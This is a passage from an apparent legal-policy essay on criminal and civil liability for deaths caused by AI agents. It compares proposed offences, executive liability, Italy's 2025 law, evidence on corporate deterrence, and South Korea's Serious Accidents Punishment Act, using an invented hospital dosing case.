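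Critics of such offences object that a company that had been careful but could not prove it would be convicted. Slabe accepts that his offence is in substance negligence with the burden of proof reversed, but replies that the company holds the evidence. It knows what tests it ran, what they found and who approved the release, while a prosecutor may struggle even to work out which records to ask for. The company would only have to show that it more likely than not took reasonable care, and British employers already carry a similar burden under the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974. The reply is convincing for a company, which cannot go to prison, as long as the company is not labelled a killer. It would be much less convincing if a conviction automatically made individual directors guilty too.

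Critics also fear that the offence would discourage careful companies from building useful systems. Slabe answers that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about". That is too confident, because nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable for a new kind of agent, and developers might not find out until they are on trial. The Act that contains section 199 also requires the government to publish advice on preventing fraud, which it did in the Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud*. Similar guidance on AI agents could partly solve the problem by telling developers, before anyone died, what precautions to take, though officials would have to revise it often.

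A more basic weakness is that Slabe's wording requires the defendant to have "developed and deployed" the system, so a business that buys an agent and runs it recklessly seems to fall outside the offence. Uber would have been covered because it built and ran its own test car, but a company that ran an AI agent built by another firm, as Air France flew an aircraft built by Airbus, would not be. A legislature could fix this by writing "developed or deployed" and letting each company defend the precautions within its power.

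### Liability without fault

A stricter rule would remove the defence. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, proposes making anyone who deploys an AI model liable for its actions as if that person had taken them. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. The post argues that regulation works best when whoever can most easily prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it. Companies would then spend money on reducing the danger rather than on paperwork that makes them look blameless.

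One reader of the post offers a better argument, that convicting developers only when they are negligent gives them a reason not to look for dangers, because a prosecutor could later use what they found. English law already has this problem with individuals because of *Rose*. Slabe's offence would largely avoid it, because a developer that had tested nothing would have no evidence for its defence, and the offence would still not convict the blameless.

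Another reader compares an AI system to a dog. If a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches, but it would be absurd to treat the owner as if they had deliberately bitten the victim. The post's author replies that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. But the law does not normally convict an employer of murder when an employee chooses to kill someone for private reasons.

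Slabe rejects strict liability for serious crimes, though he would allow it for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline. He notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined it to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Diamantis worries that strict liability would hold back innovation, and adds that if one company builds an agent, another owns it and a third runs it, a court would still have to decide whose agent it is. Florida's proposed penalties for chatbot companies could raise the same difficulties, depending on what fault the final bill requires.

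### Prosecuting executives

American law already comes close to strict liability for some executives, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, whose company had kept food in a rodent-infested warehouse. Greenberg and Brotman (2014), in *Strict Vicarious Criminal Liability for Corporations and Corporate Executives*, explain that under *Park*, an executive is liable for an employee's crime if the executive's position gave them the ability to prevent it. The executive need not have taken part in the crime or known about it, but has a defence if they were powerless to stop it.

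The advantage of applying this approach to AI companies is that executives would gain nothing by staying ignorant. A chief executive could not use never having asked to see an agent's fault reports as an excuse, because liability would depend on whether they had the power to ask and to stop the release.

The doctrine may already apply to some medical agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the US Justice Department to use it in AI cases against executives of businesses covered by federal food and drug law. If software that sets drug doses counts as a medical device, its developer's executives could face charges when the company breaks the rules on devices. The charges would be for breaking those rules, not for the patient's death. Most AI agents are not medical devices, and Congress would have to create safety duties for companies before the doctrine could apply to those agents.

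Extending the doctrine to homicide would be much harder to justify. Park was fined $250, whereas a manslaughter conviction can mean years in prison. The head of a large company has to delegate most decisions and could in theory have prevented almost anything that went wrong. Critics already object that the doctrine convicts people who did not mean to commit a crime, according to a JD Supra article on Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill to widen executives' criminal liability. A better version for AI would punish executives who failed to set up a specific safeguard that a statute made their personal responsibility. Executives would then know what they had to do, and courts would not have to guess what they might have prevented.

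### Italy's law of 2025 and offences of endangerment

All these proposals, apart from some of the regulatory charges against executives, apply only after harm has happened. A legislature can also punish a company for creating the danger. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) discusses this as one of two main approaches to crime involving AI. The other is a doctrine of "permissible risk", which protects people from liability for useful activities that remain dangerous, provided they keep the danger within acceptable limits.

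Italy has chosen to create endangerment offences. Law 132 of 2025, which took effect on 10 October 2025, authorises the government to criminalise failure to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure, whether intentional or negligent, must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security. The law also requires the government to clarify when people and companies are liable for wrongs involving AI, taking account of how much control the person actually had over the system.

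The main advantage is that prosecutors would not have to prove that a missing safeguard caused a death, which is where the first French trial over flight 447 failed. They could also act after a near miss. An intrusion into a hospital that endangered patients could be enough, even if they all survived.

The law's weakness is that it describes the offences without creating them. Parliament gave the government 12 months from October 2025 to create them by decree, and prosecutors cannot charge anyone with them until a decree defines the crime and its penalty. By contrast, the same law directly created a crime of spreading harmful deepfakes. The decrees must also specify which safety measures are compulsory. Vague requirements would leave companies unsure what to do, and overly precise ones would soon be out of date.

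### Models that no company controls

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer of such an *open-weight* model cannot switch off a downloaded copy or correct its faults. If a copy kills someone, the developer has only the power of design, one of the four powers Diamantis looks for.

Someone else usually has the remaining control over the model and benefits from it. A delivery company that runs an open-weight model in its vans, for example, can stop, modify and override it, and profits from it. Diamantis's rule would treat a death caused by the model as the company's act, while a private individual who ran the model would answer under the ordinary law. The difficult case is an agent that runs itself, with no person or company controlling it or benefiting from it. Diamantis concedes that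 his rule would be of little help there, and leaves the problem to later lawmakers.

Slabe's offence could still apply to a developer that released its model's weights publicly, because he counts public release as deployment. The developer would have to show that releasing them was reasonable, given that it could never recall the model. That seems fair if the developer knew the model was good at breaking into hospital networks, but less fair if a stranger removed the safeguards and retrained the model to do something the developer had prevented.

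One reader of the no-fault post would punish the model itself by making it illegal to run until its developer proved it safe. Others reply that innocent businesses could lose their products overnight because of something strange another customer did. Such a ban may still be sensible as a safety measure, but it would punish the model's users more than whoever was at fault.

### Whether civil liability is enough

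Compensation claims avoid many of these problems. HSF Kramer thinks courts could handle a claim over an agent's break-in through the familiar rules of duty, breach and causation, though nobody has tested whether a company is automatically liable for its agent as it is for its employees. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, would go further and make frontier developers pay for harm without proof of negligence, as the law does with people who keep wild animals. That would give developers a strong reason to prevent deaths without requiring proof of anyone's state of mind.

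Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's idea but replies that damages only move money between two parties, while a criminal court can publicly condemn what a company did, order it to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and make it reform. He adds that victims may have good reasons not to sue. Hugging Face, for example, formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which was sensible for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

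A bereaved family has less reason to protect its relationship with a developer, so a civil claim is likely after a death. But the claim may settle before it establishes what happened. Uber, for example, settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. A prosecutor can still pursue a case after the family settles, but this supports using criminal law only for conduct that deserves condemnation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that governments also urgently need independent experts who can investigate AI systems and reduce their risks before they cause harm, which neither a civil claim nor a prosecution can do for the first victim.

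### The overnight dose under Diamantis's rule and Slabe's offence

In the invented hospital case, Diamantis's rule could make the fatal dose the act of both companies. The developer designed the agent, presumably could modify it, and profited from supplying it. The hospital benefited from quicker discharges and could have switched the agent off or put a nurse in charge of it, though it did neither. The developer's state of mind would depend on the pattern in the engineer's log. If a human employee had repeatedly exceeded dose limits to meet discharge targets, a jury could easily call that reckless, so the developer might be guilty of manslaughter even though the product manager never read the log. The hospital would be harder to convict unless the agent had also given excessive doses there before. Under Slabe's offence, the developer would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable,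 and it would almost certainly fail, because it released a medical agent without anyone acting on a recorded fault. The hospital would not be guilty, because it did not develop the agent, even though it had removed the nurse and failed to notice that the alarm was off. If the developer had instead read the log, corrected the fault as well as anyone could, and tested the agent thoroughly before the overdoses started again, Slabe's defence would protect it, but it might still be convicted under Diamantis's approach because of the pattern. But if prosecutors had to prove negligence by Diamantis's statistical test, even the careless developer would escape conviction as long as its agent harmed fewer patients than the average for nurses and other AI systems.

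## Whether prosecuting companies prevents deaths

Legislators who make companies criminally liable for deaths usually hope to prevent deaths as well as punish the guilty, but it is uncertain whether prosecutions prevent any. Courts often impose fines too small to influence a large company, and researchers have found better evidence for safety inspections and bad publicity than for punishment alone. Nearly all of that evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, so only some of it applies to AI companies.

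### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the economic theory of deterrence, a company breaks the law when it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. John Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, gives the example of a crime that would earn a company $1 million and carries a 25 per cent risk of being caught. The penalty would have to be $4 million for the expected loss to equal the expected gain.

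When a company's negligence causes a death, what the company gained is usually the money it saved on a precaution. A company can skip a precaution for years without killing anyone, which lowers the expected penalty further. Suppose a developer could spend £500,000 on extra tests to cut the chance of its agent killing someone in the next year from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. If someone dies, there is a 20 per cent chance that a court will convict the developer and fine it £2 million. The tests reduce the expected fine by only £100,000 (25 per cent of 20 per cent of £2 million), so a developer that cared only about fines would not run them. To change that decision, the fine would have to be at least £10 million, or at least £2 million if every death led to a conviction.

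In Britain the chance of a conviction is probably much lower than 20 per cent, because the courts deal with only about three corporate manslaughter cases a year.

The model leaves out the compensation that companies pay, the customers they lose, and the fact that most managers do not want to kill anyone, whatever the fine. It also assumes that managers know they are taking a legal risk. Coffee points out that safety offences involve judgment, so managers can talk themselves into a dangerous decision without ever thinking of it as a crime. A heavier fine has little effect on managers who do not believe they are breaking the law.

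### What courts have charged for a death

Dividing each fine by the number of deaths gives a rough idea of how much courts have made companies pay per death in the cases described earlier.

| Case | Fine | Deaths | Fine per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Bruno explosion (PG&E) | $3 million | 8 | $375,000 |
| Southall crash (Great Western Trains) | £1.5 million | 7 | about £214,000 |
| Toronto platform collapse (Metron) | C$750,000 | 4 | C$187,500 |
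| Camp Fire (PG&E) | $3.48 million | 84 | about $41,000 |
| Flight 447 (Airbus and Air France, each) | €225,000 | 228 | about €990 |

The comparison is crude because the San Bruno and Southall fines were for safety and obstruction offences rather than for the deaths, the flight 447 fines are under appeal, and the amounts are in different currencies and from different decades. But the two disasters that killed the most people led to the smallest fines per death, because the legal maximum rose too little, or not at all, with the number of victims.

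The fines also bear little relation to what the companies could afford. Cotswold Geotechnical, with eight employees, had to pay more than a year's turnover for one death. PG&E took in about $17 billion a year, so its Camp Fire fine was less than two hours' revenue.

Fines were a small part of what the fire cost PG&E. Claims over this and other wildfires drove the company into bankruptcy in 2019, and it agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims. If the prospect of paying makes a utility more careful, most of that effect must come from compensation.

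PG&E was also still on probation over San Bruno when the Camp Fire started. Deterrence clearly failed here, but this is only one case, and the earlier conviction concerned gas pipelines, not power lines.

### The deterrence trap

Raising fines deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Coffee describes a company worth $10 million that could make $1 million from a crime, with an 8 per cent chance of being caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company has. Similarly, a small company that would be ruined by a $500,000 fine has no more to fear from one of $5 million. Coffee calls this limit the *deterrence trap*. Courts can't send a company to prison instead, as they can an individual with no money.

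The trap matters most when offenders are hard to catch, because the fine then has to be many times larger than the gain to deter them. Coffee thought most corporate crimes were easy to hide. A death is harder to hide than a bribe, but the cause of a death may be just as easy to hide. If a very ill patient dies overnight after an AI agent has ordered the wrong dose, doctors may blame the illness, and the only evidence of the error may be in the developer's logs.

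A very large fine also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Shareholders lose money, employees may lose their jobs and customers may pay higher prices. When the defendant is a public hospital, the fine takes money from patient care. Coffee argues that judges know this and therefore hesitate to impose fines large enough to deter companies.

He considers several ways round the problem. One is an "equity fine", which a company pays in new shares instead of cash, so that it does not have to cut jobs or close factories to raise the money. Another is bad publicity, which a court can order. One court made PG&E advertise its crimes. A third is probation, under which a court can supervise changes to how the company works. The value of probation depends less on deterrence than on whether the court chooses the right changes and somebody checks that the company makes them.

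Coffee also wants prosecutors to charge executives alongside the company. Prosecutors can often use the same evidence against both, and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others for a lighter sentence. A company can't serve an executive's prison sentence, and the disgrace of a conviction is a severe penalty for a person with a respectable career. But it is hard to prove that any one executive is guilty. Prosecutors failed to do so after the *Herald* disaster and did not try after the Camp Fire.

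### What researchers have measured

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, combined the results of existing studies on how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate offending, from price-fixing to pollution. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four was for punishment alone. Across ten studies of whole companies, the average correlation between punishment and better compliance was 0.08, which could be due to chance.

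Two of the four significant results were for regulatory policy, which includes inspections, and the other two were for combinations of measures. But the evidence on regulation was inconsistent, and 18 other company-level studies showed, on average, a slight effect in the opposite direction. A follow-up by the same team, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), drew on 58 studies and again found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every kind of study.

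These reviews do not prove that punishment fails. Most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies, so they could easily have missed a modest effect, and few of the studies were about deaths. But Simpson and colleagues also found that older and less rigorous studies tended to report stronger deterrence, which is a reason to distrust the studies that suggest punishment works.

The best evidence on publicity comes from the American workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2009 it began issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with $41,000 in penalties was probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first appeared in the local news. According to an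 earlier version of the study (Johnson 2017), OSHA did not disclose the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay just below it.

After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations than they would otherwise have had, and fewer serious accidents. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), workplaces improved only in areas where trade unions were strong.

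OSHA's penalties in this study were not criminal, so the study is not direct evidence about prosecution. A manslaughter trial would attract more attention than a press release about missing guardrails. But trials are rare and take place years after the event, whereas OSHA usually sets its penalties within weeks of an inspection.

Inspections seem to reduce injuries too, though probably not by as much as researchers first thought. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian firms that the regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar firms it had not inspected. The US Department of Labor's appraisal of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, reports that injuries fell by 9.5 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent, with no sign of harm to sales or jobs. The department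 rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers had chosen the comparison firms by matching rather than at random.

The same team later studied a real lottery, which OSHA had used to choose which of 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces outside construction to put on its inspection list. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that workplaces on the list had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). OSHA never inspected some workplaces on the list and did inspect some of the others, so the effect of an inspection may be larger. Each inspection cost about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries that would have kept someone off work, which would be good value if the estimate is right.

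No government could choose at random which companies to prosecute for manslaughter, so the evidence on prosecution will always be weaker than evidence from a randomised study. For example, comparing deaths before and after Britain's 2007 Act would prove little, because the Act took effect in April 2008, shortly before a recession that reduced building work, and it has led to few cases since.

Australian states offer a better comparison, because they made industrial manslaughter an offence at different times: Queensland in 2017, Victoria in 2020 and New South Wales in 2024. Researchers can check whether deaths fell faster in the states that acted first. But each state has only dozens of workplace deaths a year, so chance could hide a moderate effect, and there have been few convictions to deter employers.

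### The *Sewol* and the Korean Act

South Korea has tried the threat of prison on a larger scale than any of these countries. On 16 April 2014 the ferry *Sewol* capsized off its south-west coast, killing 304 people, most of them pupils on a school trip. The ferry was carrying far more cargo than its safety limits allowed, and its owner had added cabins that made it less stable. The crew told passengers to stay where they were, then left the ship without them.

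Korean courts sentenced the captain, Lee Joon-seok, to life in prison for murder, because he had abandoned the passengers knowing they would probably die. The ferry company's chief executive, Kim Han-sik, went to prison for seven years for offences that included causing the deaths by negligence. English prosecutors had won no convictions after the *Herald* sank. In Korea, though, the company itself could not be guilty of homicide, because the general criminal code applies only to human beings.

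Public anger over the *Sewol* and later deaths at work led to the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021). Whoever runs a business, or has comparable responsibility for its safety, must set up a safety system with enough staff and money, act to prevent accidents from recurring, obey safety regulators' orders, and make sure the business can comply with safety law. If a breach of these duties leads to a death, the executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won, unless it took proper care to prevent the breach.

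The Act therefore still requires a guilty executive, but the offence is managing safety badly, so prosecutors do not have to show that the executive took part in the events that killed someone. The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and two years later for smaller ones. Its rules on workplace accidents exempt businesses with fewer than five employees.

Courts have imposed much lighter penalties than the maximums the Act allows. Asia Business Daily reports that the first 22 rulings were all convictions, but only three chief executives went to prison. Company fines ranged from 20 million won to 2 billion won. The newspaper also reports the results of a later National Assembly Research Service review of all 1,252 cases under the Act. Investigators had not finished investigating 73 per cent of the cases. Judges had suspended 85.7 per cent of prison sentences,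 compared with 36.5 per cent in ordinary criminal cases, and acquitted 10.7 per cent of defendants, about three times the usual rate. The average fine was 72.8 million won, less than 2 per cent of the maximum for a company.

In September 2025 a trial court sentenced the chief executive of Aricell, a battery maker, to 15 years in prison over a factory fire that had killed 23 people, but suspended sentences were still normal in 2026. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that, of the 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of that year, 36 received suspended sentences and one went straight to prison. According to BizHankook's *Will the Supreme Court Establish Sentencing Guidelines*, the justice minister blamed this on the lack of sentencing guidelines for the Act.

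### Whether the Korean Act has saved lives

Deaths at work have fallen since the Act took effect. The labour ministry investigated 510 deaths in the first nine months of 2022, 459 in the same period of 2023, 443 in 2024, 457 in 2025 and 366 in 2026 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September*, 2026), a fall of 28 per cent in four years.

However, the rate of fatal accidents was already falling long before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) shows that it dropped from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, or about 6 per cent a year. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of deaths recorded by the ministry fell by less than 4 per cent a year. Kang's figures come from insurance records and the ministry's from its own investigations, so the two are not strictly comparable, but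 they don't suggest that the Act made deaths fall faster in its first three years.

Changes in the amount of building work could also affect the figures. Construction has the most fatal accidents of any Korean industry, according to BizHankook, so a slump in building would reduce deaths even without a change in the law.

Park, Woo and Lee tried to isolate the Act's effect by comparing businesses it covered from 2022 with smaller ones it did not cover until 2024. They checked whether the gap between the two groups changed after 2022, which removes the influence of anything that affected both equally. They found no significant fall in injuries or deaths, although rates of occupational disease fell in construction. The study had only two years of data after the Act began. Smaller businesses also knew the Act would soon cover them and may have started to prepare, which would make it look less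 effective than it was.

Asia Business Daily's *113 Workers Die from Industrial Accidents at Top 10 Construction Companies* also found no decline in deaths after 2022 at the country's ten largest builders, which the Act covered from the start.

Most of the improvement came in 2026, when deaths fell by 91. The Act's penalties had not changed, but *South Korea sharpens labour and safety enforcement in 2026* (Kim, Cho et al., 2026) describes a large increase in the number of inspectors. President Lee Jae-myung credited the labour minister's work on prevention and on-site supervision (Asia Business Daily, 2026). Construction accounted for 60 of the 91 fewer deaths, and fatal falls dropped by more than a third. Better inspection would produce this pattern, because inspectors can easily spot a missing guardrail, but a fall in building work could produce it too. Deaths in manufacturing rose, partly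 because of a factory fire in March that killed 14 workers.

A new financial penalty cannot explain the fall, because the National Assembly approved it after the nine months had ended. Edaily's *산재로 年 3명 넘게 사망하면 '영업이익 5%' 과징금 낸다* (2026) reports that the Assembly voted on 1 October to let the government charge a company up to 5 per cent of its operating profit if three or more workers die in a year.

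The Act may still have helped. An executive who ignores a safety regulator's order breaches the Act and faces prison if someone dies as a result, so executives probably take inspectors' orders more seriously than they did before 2022. That would fit Simpson and colleagues' finding that combinations of measures work better than punishment alone. Nobody can yet tell from the national figures how much of the fall in 2026 was due to the inspectors and how much to the criminal law that backs their orders.

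Some employers have responded to the Act in ways that protect executives more than workers. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes staff spending their time on paperwork that would clear the boss after an accident. In *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, Park and Hahn (2024) use game theory to conclude that making executives more liable does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result depends partly on how much control executives have over what workers do. An executive who cannot influence what happens on site may find it easier to prepare a defence than to prevent an accident.

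### Prosecution and the reporting of near misses

Prosecution could even lead to more deaths if people who fear a trial stop reporting their mistakes. Aviation depends on such reports, because a near miss can reveal the same danger as a crash and near misses are far more common. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA instead of to the regulator that licenses pilots. The regulator will not normally punish an unintentional breach if the pilot reports it within ten days. British railway workers have a service called CIRAS, which passes on their safety concerns without naming the workers.

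Protection from punishment seems to make people more willing to report mistakes. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Denmark also made reporting compulsory at the same time, so immunity does not explain the whole increase. Dutch controllers reported fewer incidents after prosecutors charged some of their colleagues over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport. More reports do not automatically mean fewer accidents, but a safety department can hardly fix problems that nobody reports.

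This is a good reason not to prosecute a pilot or nurse for an honest mistake they reported themselves, but a much weaker reason not to prosecute a company. The American scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and European aviation law does not protect people who deliberately break the rules or seriously disregard an obvious risk. A company can also be at fault for what it does with the reports, as Air France was when it was convicted partly for handling its crews' reports poorly. An airline that wants to avoid a similar conviction has to collect reports and use them.

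A company might still decide that keeping fewer records is safest, since prosecutors cannot use a report that was never written. The law can discourage this by requiring companies to record and disclose dangerous incidents, protecting employees who report them, and punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already punishes companies that withhold safety information. AI developers generally have no equivalent of the aviation schemes, so an engineer who reports a fault may be creating evidence against their employer or themselves.

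### How much of this applies to AI companies

OSHA's methods work on large numbers of similar employers, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Their executives would all hear about the first manslaughter conviction of a rival, so one case might have an unusually large effect. Researchers would struggle to measure that effect with so few companies. The evidence on inspections and publicity applies much more directly to deployers, such as a hospital or warehouse that uses an AI agent, because they are ordinary employers.

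The deterrence trap doesn't matter for the largest developers, because they can afford fines large enough to deter them. They could easily pay £20 million, the top of Britain's sentencing range for corporate manslaughter. The threat is small because the law sets fines too low for companies of this size, which a legislature can change. Korea's new penalty rises with profit, but an AI developer can be worth many billions while making a loss, so a percentage of revenue would work better. The trap still applies to a start-up that releases a dangerous agent and has few assets for a court to take.

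Delays as long as the one in the flight 447 case would weaken deterrence further. The managers who approved a release might have moved to another company before a trial ended, and a distant penalty has less influence on a manager under pressure to release a product this month. The developer would probably have replaced the agent before a court ordered it fixed, so a court would do better to order changes to how the company tests and approves all its agents.

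The findings about inspection are the most encouraging, but no government has an inspectorate for AI developers with anything like OSHA's reach. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, which covered less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they regulate. There are so few leading AI developers that a much smaller inspectorate could visit each of them often. It would need staff who understood the systems and a legal right to see test results and fault logs, or it would have little to report in press releases about developers' safety failures.

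Publicity might also work less well on AI developers. In Johnson's study the people in danger were the workers, and employers improved safety when unions were strong enough to demand it. The people an AI agent is likely to kill are patients, pedestrians and other outsiders, who have little power over the company that built it. Engineers might pressure the company instead, since it needs them and they can easily find another job, but the OSHA evidence doesn't show that they would do so for strangers.

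### The overnight dose under the Korean Act

In the invented hospital case the victim was not a worker, so a Korean prosecutor would have to rely on the part of the Act that protects the public. It covers deaths caused by defective products, and the Act defines a product as manufactured movable property. An agent built into a drug pump would probably qualify, but one that the hospital used over the internet might not. If the agent qualified, the prosecutor could charge whoever had overall charge of the developer, or of its safety work, with failing to set up a system that caught the fault before release. The hospital would be harder to convict, because it neither made nor sold the agent. Having someone read the fault log would have cost the developer almost nothing, so even a small expected fine should have been enough of a deterrent if anybody there had thought about the risk. But the threat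 of a fine might not persuade the hospital to keep a night nurse on the ward. Suppose that the nurse costs £150,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a fatal overdose from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance of conviction and a £1 million fine, keeping the nurse reduces the hospital's expected fines by only £20,000 a year. The operations director would need another reason to do so, such as concern for the patients or an inspector's order.
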